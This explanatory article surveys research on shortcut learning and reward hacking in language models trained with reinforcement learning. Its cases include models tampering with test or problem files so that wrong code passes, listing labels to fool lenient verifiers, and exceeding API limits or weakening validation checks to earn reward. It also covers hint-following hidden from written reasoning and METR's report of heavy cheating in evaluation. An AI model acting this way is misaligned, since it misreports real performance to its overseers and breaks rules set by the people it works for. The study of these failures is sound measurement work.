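With a quarter of the text deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12, two tests of mathematics with images. With all the text deleted, it gained close to zero on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. Results on physics were noisier, but the gains there also fell to near zero when all the text was deleted. These gains are measured at the best point in training, so noise inflates them somewhat, but by far less than 26 points.

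The gains therefore depended on the text. The model might have learned which answers tend to go with which wording, or it might have practised mathematics and physics on whatever the text still contained. Deleting all the text removes the material for both, so it can't distinguish between them. Deleting one kind of text at a time is more informative. In mathematics, the answer options were a visible source of the gains, which suggests that the model partly learned to exploit them. In physics, the gains remained after most deletions of a single kind of text, such as the numbers or the formulas.

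Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned to put its answer where the verifier could extract it. They measured the accuracy gains of a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after it had reached 90% of the formatting reward. Its accuracy on MMK12 still rose by 21.2 points when it trained with real images and by 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse, it rose by 9.6 points with real images and 3.9 with black ones.

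The images sometimes mattered. On MathVerse, training without them produced less than half the gain of training with them. Training with images was also clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. A developer therefore can't assume that the same share of every accuracy gain is independent of the images.

### Reading a marked value and finding an unmarked one

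To see what a model learns without images, Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on geometry questions for 100 steps of GRPO. They trained three models with the real diagrams, three with text captions, three with a blank gray image and three with no image. They then tested each model on held-out questions, both with the real diagram and without any image.

| Training | Accuracy with the diagram | Accuracy without an image |
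|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Captions | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| No images | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Gray images | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on gray images produced 52% of the accuracy gain from training it on real diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 92%. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because the share was still 51% on the 497 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model answered readably before training.

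However, every trained model lost most of its accuracy when the diagram was missing. For the model trained on real diagrams, the drop grew from 10.7 points to 30.9. Even the model trained on gray images scored 20 points higher with the diagram than without it, so it had learned something from text that helped it answer questions about pictures.

So in this case, dependence on the image increased along with accuracy. Accuracy when guessing without an image also rose, but only by 3 to 4 points.

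Ye and colleagues then looked at which visual skills had improved. In one test of 300 pairs of plots, an arrow marks a point and the model has to read its value. In another test of 600 pairs of images, the question names a point and the model has to find it before reading its coordinate. In both tests, the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair.

On the marked points, the share of pairs answered correctly rose by 14.3 percentage points after training on real diagrams, 13.8 after gray images and 10.8 after no images. On the named points, training on real diagrams raised it by only 1.8 points. The 90% interval for that change, −0.3 to 4.0, lies inside the 5-point equivalence margin set beforehand, so the change was small as well as hard to detect. Training on gray images lowered the share by 2.8 points. The models had improved at reading a value when a mark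 showed where to look, and they could learn that without seeing diagrams during training.

### When longer training makes the model worse at finding things

The 100-step runs did not train the *vision encoder*, the part of the model that converts an image into its internal representation. Ye and colleagues also trained the encoder in two further runs, which lasted 400 steps and always used real diagrams. Accuracy on the geometry questions rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other.

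The ability to find named points rose slightly at first, then fell between steps 100 and 400 by 7.0 percentage points in the first run and 5.2 in the second. Both falls exceed sampling noise. The two models finished at 40.7% and 41.3% of pairs, against 45.5% for the untrained model. These shortfalls of 4.8 and 4.2 percentage points are less certain, because their unpaired standard error is about 2.9 points and both runs answered the same questions, so an unlucky choice of questions would affect both.

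A skill can get worse without the model taking a shortcut more often. The wrong answers give some indication of what happened, although this analysis used the three models trained on gray images for 100 steps. Each model got 45 to 51 pairs wrong that the untrained model had answered correctly, and these were mostly the same pairs across the three models. The overlap between the three sets was 0.661 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011 expected by chance.

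All three models were wrong on 40 images from these pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The answers took 11 different values, so the models weren't just defaulting to a single number. On 29 of the 39, at least one model trained on real diagrams also gave that wrong answer. This suggests that training, with or without images, strengthened errors to which the original model was already prone, but it doesn't establish that those errors came from guessing based on the wording.

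### Questions that require the image

Ye and colleagues next used the same algorithm and kind of reward to train models on questions about their constructed coordinate scenes, where the target is a point such as the lowest one. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter model answered these questions correctly only 0.3% of the time, so guessing earned almost no reward.

They trained it on 2,880 such prompts and tested it on new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene. Accuracy at finding the point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on gray images now gave almost no improvement. After 30 steps, the models trained on real images were ahead by an average of 35.4 percentage points across four seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

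Another version reintroduced a shortcut by adding a caption to each training prompt from which the model could work out the answer. The images and the reward stayed the same. By step 30, these models were earning 97–99% of the reward for correct answers. When tested with the image alone, they had improved by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the models trained without captions, a gap of 20.3 points (95% interval across seeds, 16.3 to 24.3).

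This directly shows that a high success rate in training can hide what the model has learned. The captions let the model earn the reward without looking at the images, although it still could, and it learned much less about how to look at them.

The mixture of training questions can make accuracy and visual skill move in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues combined the constructed scenes with ordinary questions in different proportions and trained for 30 steps on each mixture. They measured accuracy on 4,239 ordinary questions and the change in the model's ability to find points in scenes with 20 points.

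| Training questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Change in finding points |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 50.9% | – |
| Ordinary only | 54.8% | −1.0 points |
| One third constructed | 51.9% | +27.5 |
| Constructed only | 41.9% | +33.0 |

The model with the highest accuracy on ordinary questions was the only trained model that did not improve at finding points. The model that improved most at finding points became less accurate on ordinary questions, where its score fell by 9 points. Most of that loss was on multiple-choice questions, which the constructed scenes don't include, so some of it may come from a lack of practice with the format. Each row is a single training run, but the differences in the last column are far larger than the variation between seeds in the other experiments with these scenes.

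### A hint that is right three times in four

Following a planted hint is easier to count than image use, because a model can use an image a little or a lot. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on multiplication and division problems that included a sentence saying a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right for 75% of the problems. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was numerically correct.

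Accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score a model would get by copying every hint, while the share of wrong hints the model followed rose sharply. Jia and colleagues show both results as training curves and don't give the size of the test set, but the curves clearly diverge.

The reward explains why. Suppose the model's own calculations are right with probability q, whatever the hint. When the hint is right, copying beats calculating by 1 − q on average. When the hint is wrong, copying loses by q. Across all the problems, the average advantage of copying is

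0.75 × (1 − q) − 0.25 × q = 0.75 − q

Copying therefore earns more reward until the model's own accuracy exceeds 75%. This calculation ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives some groups more weight than others. Even so, the reward strongly favours copying for a small model that is unreliable at arithmetic, and the model does not practise arithmetic on the attempts where it copies.

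The hints are wrong on a quarter of the problems, so a model that copies every hint scores 75% overall, the same as a model that ignores hints and calculates correctly 75% of the time. The copying model scores 100% when the hint is right and 0% when it is wrong, while the other scores 75% in both cases. This difference appears only if the researcher reports the problems with wrong hints separately, as a conflict test. Even a 20-point improvement on those problems would raise overall accuracy by only 5 points.

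Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training with four modified ways of updating the model. In one, called CoT Gradient, only the written reasoning contributes directly to the parameter changes, not the prompt or the final answer. This version was substantially more accurate than the others on problems with wrong hints. All four modifications made the model mention the hint more often in its reasoning, but only CoT Gradient brought such a large improvement on wrong hints. A model can therefore mention a hint more often without becoming much less dependent on it.

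They also tested whether the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning or directly from the prompt. They changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change shifted the model's answer more. During ordinary training, the hint's influence came increasingly from the prompt directly and less through the reasoning, which seldom mentioned the hint.

Hints can influence models trained without them. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when testing it on 1,000 problems. The models with and without the CoT Gradient modification were about equally accurate on problems without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates.

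The two models differed in how often their reasoning revealed that they had followed a hint. Under ordinary training, replies that followed a hint became less likely to mention it over time. With CoT Gradient, the share of such replies that contained some trace of the hint levelled off at around 90%. Neither accuracy nor the rate of hint following would have distinguished the two models. A developer who measured hint following by counting only the replies that mention a hint would see the rate fall in the ordinary model, partly because that model mentioned hints less often when it followed them.

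### Stories that simple rules can answer

Besides planted hints, datasets can contain shortcuts that nobody intended. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that simple rules are enough to answer most of the questions in several popular datasets that test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical question describes someone who leaves a room before an object is moved, then asks where that person thinks the object is.

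One of them is ExploreToM. When a question asks for a room, naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time, and this rule covers 58% of the dataset. For the remaining questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules score 0.58 × 98% + 0.42 × 72% = 87%. A third rule raises this to 91%, and none of the three requires tracking what anyone believes.

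Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM with GRPO, asking it to write out its reasoning. They used the same method on OpenToM, a dataset where they found no such shortcuts. Two stronger language models then scored the reasoning for logical consistency out of 10.

| Training dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 94.3% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
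| OpenToM | 46.4% | 89.1% | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Both accuracy gains are very large, but reasoning quality fell in one case and rose in the other. The consistency score for ExploreToM may be low because a model that has learned a simple rule needs only a few words to reach its answer, which leaves the judging models little logic to assess. In that case, the model would still be taking a shortcut, but the low score would not mean that its reasoning had become incoherent.

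A second score, which rated whether the reasoning stayed true to the story without inventing events, rose from 3.2 to 9.8 after training on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues regard this rise as meaningless, because a model that says very little has few chances to invent anything. A developer who measured only this score would have thought the reasoning had improved enormously.

Written reasoning also didn't help on ExploreToM. A version of the model trained to answer directly scored 96.1%, slightly more than the 94.3% of the version that reasoned first. On OpenToM, the version that reasoned first scored 89.1%, compared with 78.7% for the one that answered directly. We would expect this if rules were enough for ExploreToM but not for OpenToM.

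This evidence doesn't prove that the trained model used the rules that Zhong and colleagues identified. Its accuracy exceeds the 91% that those rules achieve, so it must sometimes have answered in another way. A conflict test, using stories in which the last container mentioned is the wrong answer, would show whether the model used those rules.

The model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, another dataset of stories about beliefs, fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. All six trained models, which covered two sizes and three training methods, lost between 6.0 and 9.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But two of the six used ordinary supervised training on the right answers, so the drop is not specific to reinforcement learning.

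Hi-ToM is also a poor test of genuine reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found that a model can answer 95% of its questions by naming the object's location when the outermost person in the question leaves the scene. A fall in accuracy on Hi-ToM shows that what the model learned from ExploreToM did not transfer, but a rise could have come from another shortcut. OpenToM provides a more useful comparison. Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts in OpenToM or ToMATO, and training on OpenToM with written reasoning raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%.

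### Needless searches on mathematics problems

The tool-use experiments by Yang and colleagues measured most directly how the model reached its answers, because every search leaves a record. The training data were 500 factual questions, each with a cue, and 500 mathematics problems without it from a collection called DeepMath. Over 30 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on factual questions not used in training rose from about 45% to 75%.

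The web-index label, which raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points, was one of three such cues. Another was the tag [REFERENCE]. The trained model's results on DeepMath problems with and without this tag show how differently accuracy and behaviour can respond:

| | With the tag | Without the tag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 57.8% | −1.4 points |
| Search rate | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 points |

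Yang and colleagues do not state how many questions the test has. Their accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 questions. The search rates may count tool calls or repeated attempts instead of questions, because 9.5% of 500 is 47.5, which is not a whole number. If both rates came from 500 independent questions, the 95% interval would be −7.5 to 4.7 points for the accuracy difference and 4.9 to 10.5 points for the search difference.

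The uncertainty about the test size hardly matters for the searches, because a difference of 7.7 points would exceed the noise with about 70 questions in each condition. Detecting the tag's effect on accuracy, a difference of 1.4 points, would take about 9,600 questions in each condition, or somewhat fewer with a paired comparison.

Comparing the model before and after training shows the same pattern. On DeepMath problems with the tag, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 56.4%, while the search rate rose from 0.1% to 9.5%. A model trained on the same questions without tags searched on only 2.0% of tagged problems, so most of the increase came from the link between the tag and factual questions in training. However, each figure comes from one training run.

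### How reliable does a cue have to be?

In those runs, the cue appeared only on factual questions. Yang and colleagues also varied how often one cue, the instruction to put the answer between a pair of tags, was paired with searching during training, from 100% of the examples with the cue down to 50%. They tested each model on DeepMath problems with and without the cue.

| Share paired with searching | Extra searches with the cue | Accuracy difference with the cue |
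|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | −8.6 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| 80% | +11.7 | −3.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| 60% | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| 50% | +2.1 | −5.2 |

The extra searches nearly disappear at 70% reliability and below, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a possible threshold. The evidence for its location is weak because each level has only one run, and a single unusual run at 70% or 80% would move it. If three of the six runs had adopted the shortcut for reasons unrelated to the cue's reliability, there would be only a 5% chance that they were the three with the most reliable cues. So reliability probably matters, but the table doesn't show exactly how reliable the cue must be.

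The accuracy column would have misled anyone looking for the shortcut. The cue lowered accuracy by 5.4 points at 60%, where it caused almost no extra searches, and by only 1.6 points at 90%, where it caused many. With 500 questions, the standard error of these differences would be about 3.1 points, so only the difference in the top row is clearly larger than the noise.

### Do shortcuts form only for tools the model uses well?

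Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the model has learned to use reliably. They suggest that more capable models may therefore be more vulnerable. During training, the model improved at factual questions but made little progress on DeepMath, where its accuracy stayed at about 45–50%. In the reverse experiment, they attached programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. These cues caused little needless use of Python on factual questions.

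The two experiments differed in both the wording of the cues and what the model had learned. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers swapped the cues, pairing those that suggested a search with mathematics and those that suggested code with factual questions. Each cell of the table gives the range of changes in needless tool use caused by three cues, each tried on two test sets.

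| Wording of the cue | Attached to factual questions: extra searches on mathematics | Attached to mathematics: extra Python use on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Suggests code | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The highest figure in the bottom right cell, 5.2 points, overstates the effect of training on the cue, because the same line of code raised Python use by 4.1 points in a model trained without it.

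Large effects appear only in the top left cell, where the model had learned to use the tool and the wording suggested that tool. Learning to search was not enough, since cues that suggest code triggered hardly any searches. The swap is good evidence that the wording matters, because both cells in the left-hand column involve the same tool and the same factual questions.

The evidence about competence is much weaker. The table's 12 training runs compare only two tools, each with its own subject. The left and right columns differ in whether the model improved, but also in the tool (a search engine or Python) and the type of test question (mathematical or factual). A model might be more willing to search the web during a mathematics problem than to write a program to find out who wrote a novel, however well it had learned to do either. Adding more cues would not remove this difficulty.

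Another possible explanation is that GRPO reinforces a tool only where using it helps replies score better. Searching presumably helped on the factual questions, where accuracy rose, so training repeatedly rewarded searching when the cue was present. Python may not have helped on the mathematics problems, where accuracy stayed flat. Under this explanation, the strength of the reward for using a tool matters directly, while the model's skill with the tool matters only indirectly.

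The two explanations make different predictions for a model that is excellent at using a tool. If competence makes a model vulnerable, this model should learn the shortcut easily. If learning the shortcut depends on the reward instead, the model should learn it slowly or not at all, because nearly all of its replies would be right and most groups of replies would produce no update. Researchers could test this on problems where Python clearly helps, by training one model until it uses Python well and then introducing the cue, and giving another model the cue from the start.

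## What if the score counts the shortcut as success?

In the experiments on images, hints and needless searches, the answer key was reliable, so a model could raise its score only by giving more right answers. But a program that checks code may accept code that doesn't solve the problem, and a benchmark may contain questions that appeared, with their answers, in the model's training text. In either case, accuracy can rise because the model takes the shortcut more often.

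### How a flawed verifier distorts a gain

Let T be the share of attempts that really succeed, and f the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts by mistake. If the verifier also accepts every real success, then

score = T + (1 − T) × f

Suppose T rises from 40% to 60% while f stays at 10%. The score rises from 46% to 64%. Both scores are too high, but the gain is 18 points instead of the true 20, so a constant error rate makes progress look slightly smaller than it is. If f grows, the score can rise without any real progress. For example, if T stays at 40% and the model learns to trigger the verifier's mistakes, raising f from 10% to 50%, the score rises from 46% to 70%.

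Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they describe, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a certain word. The model trained with that verifier had a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

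This fits how GRPO reinforces whichever method earns reward more often. Exploiting a flaw that always earns reward beats an honest method that sometimes fails, but exploiting one that works half the time loses to an honest method that is usually right.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". It can avoid the reasoning by listing the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label will accept the list.

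They separate lists from rules with *isomorphic perturbation testing*:

1. The model writes one answer, in the form of a small logic program.
2. A lenient verifier runs the program on the original puzzle and accepts it if it picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones.
3. The tester renames every train and car but leaves colours, lengths and other attributes alone.
4. A strict verifier runs the same program on the renamed puzzle.

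An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the lenient verifier but fails the strict one. A list of train names fails the strict verifier because no train has those names any more, while a rule about red cars passes both.

This test compares a loose score with a strict one, but it avoids two of the usual problems. The model answers only once, so randomness in its replies can't create a gap between the scores. A gap also can't arise by accident, as it could with answers that happened to be divisible by 5, because a program that mentions no names behaves identically on both puzzles. The test also catches disguised lists, which GPT-5 sometimes produced by writing what looked like a rule about cars but naming the individual cars in it. However, a program that listed the eastbound trains by describing each one's colours and lengths would still pass after the renaming.

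These results are from the hardest of the benchmark's four tiers, each of which has 250 puzzles. Helff and colleagues report accuracy under the strict verifier, and adding the shortcuts to that figure gives the score under the lenient verifier.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Shortcuts out of 250 | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
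| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano has the highest lenient score in the table, well ahead of GPT-5, but it found a valid rule for only 3% of the puzzles.

Even strict accuracy is a poor guide to the shortcut rate. When GPT-5 mini spent more effort on each puzzle, it produced more real rules, which raised its strict accuracy from 8% to 44%, but it also produced more lists, which raised its shortcut count from 0 to 59.

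Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, because the models they class as trained without RLVR never took it. The finished models are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so Helff and colleagues are presuming which of them were trained with RLVR. Of the three OLMo models, whose RLVR training is public, two took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, took 13. It had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, which suggests that the shortcut can appear late in training.

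### Two training runs with different verifiers

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in the verifier that decided the reward, which had a maximum of 10.

In the run with the lenient verifier, the lenient and strict rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient reward kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. A developer watching only the training reward would have seen steady improvement, though nearly all the gain in the second half came from shortcuts. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

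There was only one run of each kind, but there is good reason to expect the difference, because the strict verifier gives no reward for a list of names. We can be less sure that the second model learned to find general rules. The strict verifier was used both to reward that model and to measure its shortcuts, so a model that had learned to describe the trains one by one would also show no gap.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

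A model faces a similar choice in programming when it can change the files that decide its score. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns both. It can write a correct expression, or it can tamper with either file so that a wrong expression passes. The model is rewarded for passing the test. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows whether the model solved it.

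Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to tamper with the files, and the other six became better at the arithmetic. So a rising score can reflect real improvement even when the verifier is exploitable.

They then gave those six models supervised training before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. The filter kept them because it checked only whether the test passed. After reinforcement learning, two of the six models tampered heavily, because those few examples had been enough to make them try the shortcut.

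One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up passing by tampering on 85.0% of attempts, so it solved at most 15% of the problems. When it always chose its most likely next token, it passed by tampering on 96.3% of attempts and solved at most 3.7%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions from the supervised data and repeated the training, the model solved about 78% of the problems and hardly tampered. A developer who compared the two versions by test score would have preferred the one that tampered.

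The models also differed in how they tampered. Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned the shortcut through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the problem to one it could solve. A monitor that checked only the test file would have missed all of Qwen2.5-3B's shortcuts, which made up about 60% of that model's attempts.

The behaviour carried over to HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, where Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. To separate shortcuts from bugs, they had GPT-5 nano judge whether a solution was written to fit the visible cases. Among solutions that passed those cases, the share it flagged rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B.

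### Shortcuts beside correct answers

A solution can contain the exploit and still pass both the flawed check and the strict one. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The tests had a flaw that let a solution interfere with them. Before training, the model used or tried to use the flaw in 0.09% of replies. It discovered the flaw within about 100 training steps. By the end, about 79% of its replies to a separate set of problems passed only because of the exploit.

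In about another 14% of replies, the code was correct but the model still tried to override the tests. The gap between the loose and strict scores misses these replies, so it would put the shortcut rate at 79%, although the model attempted the shortcut in about 93% of replies. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging whether the shortcut has been suppressed.

### More work by forbidden means

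Sometimes the reward measures real work accurately but leaves out a rule about how to do it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on simulated office tasks whose instructions stated the rules. In the API task, the model completes jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limit how many it may send. Exceeding the limit gets more jobs done and earns more reward. In the Validation task, the model repairs something and publishes a report on the repair. The reward depends on the report, so the model can earn more by weakening the checks or reusing an old report.

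Shen calls it a *profitable violation* when the model breaks a rule and earns more than any attempt that followed the rules could have. Each rate below comes from 48 attempts, and the Wilson intervals assume the attempts are independent.

| | API | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations before training | 6 of 48 (5.9% to 24.7%) | 1 of 48 (0.4% to 10.9%) |
| Profitable violations after training | 34 of 48 (56.8% to 81.8%) | 48 of 48 (92.6% to 100%) |
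| Real work before, with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.926 |
| Real work after, with wider permission | 0.999 | 0.208 |

These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 48 attempts are two tries at each of 24 tasks. If the second tries added no information, the intervals for the API task would widen to 4.3–31.0% before training and 50.8–85.1% after. They still wouldn't overlap, so random variation in the tasks and replies sampled can't plausibly explain the rise. But Shen tested only one trained model for each task.

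In both tasks, the reward rose and the model broke the rules far more often. In Validation, the actual repairs got much worse, so checking them would have exposed the problem. In the API task, checking the actual work would have shown a real improvement. The model did more work even when it had permission for all the requests it needed, so it had become more capable.

However, most of the model's gain under the strict limit seems to have come from breaking that limit. With the limit in force, the share of real work it did rose from 0.675 to 0.908. A third model, trained with a penalty for violations, broke the limit in only 8.3% of attempts and did 0.689 of the work.

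Tests without a tight limit also failed to reveal the violations. Shen trained a model on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded breaking the limit. The model made profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted API attempts early in training and in 97.9% after longer training on the same mixture. With wider permission, real work measured 0.999 at the early stage and 1.000 after the longer training.

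### One model with three scores

The same problem affects evaluations of the most capable models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

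METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
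| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably underestimates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes treats finding the expected answer as equivalent to working it out. Excluding them would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts would make it look too capable. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

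METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Over 270 hours would be a huge advance. A reader comparing the two models could therefore find almost no progress or an enormous improvement in the same attempts, depending on how shortcuts are scored. Scoring would be less ambiguous on tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, because every pass would be a shortcut.

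### Gains from random rewards

A score can also mislead even when every answer marked correct is right. If the test questions were in the model's training text, the model may recall the answers, and its accuracy will then overstate how well it can solve new problems.

Suspicion that the score can count a shortcut as success grew when researchers rewarded a model at random. Gupta and Joshi recount that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while training it with random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

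The first is *clipping*, a limit in GRPO on how far each update can change the probability of a token. Random rewards push the model in all directions, and the pushes should roughly cancel out. But clipping might limit some pushes more than others, leaving a net push towards what the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code, and doing so more often might raise its score.

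Later work has weakened this explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis that found the effect of clipping too small to account for the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible replies. It is also unclear whether more code would help. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models were more accurate in ordinary language than in code on their training problems, though MATH-500 may be different.

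*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation, contamination, in which reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use answers it has memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh benchmark. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, though its problems are also harder. Reconstructing a question shows that the model has seen it, but doesn't show that the model answers it from memory.

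The third explanation is that the model was already strong. An accurate model produces fewer wrong replies for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does less harm and may allow some improvement. This would also explain gains in models from other families.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that neither contamination nor current accuracy is enough to explain gains from random rewards. They tested OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with published versions from throughout its training, on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorised the answers. Some runs with random rewards still produced large gains.

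To test the role of current accuracy, the researchers took two versions of the model, one from the end of the main training on general text and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored replies with the same random rewards, 16 times each, so any difference in the results had to come from the models.

| Source of the replies | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
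|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of replies, so the number of wrong replies that happened to earn a reward can't be the only factor. But the 80.0% comes from a single lucky run. That run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained an average of only about 0.4. The last row is better evidence because its average gain would be about 12 points even without its best run.

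Mao and colleagues think that random rewards can bring out abilities the model already has but doesn't reliably use. They also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, so there were no problems to solve or remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Earlier exposure could still have had a milder effect, since the later version's extra data may have made it familiar with this kind of problem.

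Recalling a memorised answer is a shortcut because it bypasses the work that the problem was meant to require, but making better use of an existing ability is not. A large gain from random rewards could come from either, so it doesn't prove that the model is relying on memory. But a similar gain from correct rewards can't be credited to the pressure against wrong answers, because random rewards exert no such pressure.

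A developer can check for both problems by adding a training run with random rewards, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did in their work on Greek, and by testing the model on questions written after its training data was collected.

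## If the measured shortcut rate falls, has the behaviour gone?

A developer can measure how often the model takes the shortcut before and after training. On the geometry developer's 200 conflict questions, this rate fell from 40% to 15%, far more than sampling noise would produce. She still has to find out whether the model became less inclined to take the shortcut, whether it had less reason or opportunity to take it on the test, or whether her detector missed more cases.

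### Less need for the shortcut

Suppose the geometry model takes the shortcut on 5% of the questions it could solve from the diagram and on 40% of those it couldn't. Before training, it can solve half of the test questions, so its shortcut rate is 22.5%. After training, it can solve 80% of them, and the rate falls to 12%. The rate almost halves because the model can solve more of the questions, but it still takes the shortcut on 40% of those it can't. On a harder test where it could solve only half of the questions, the rate would return to 22.5%.

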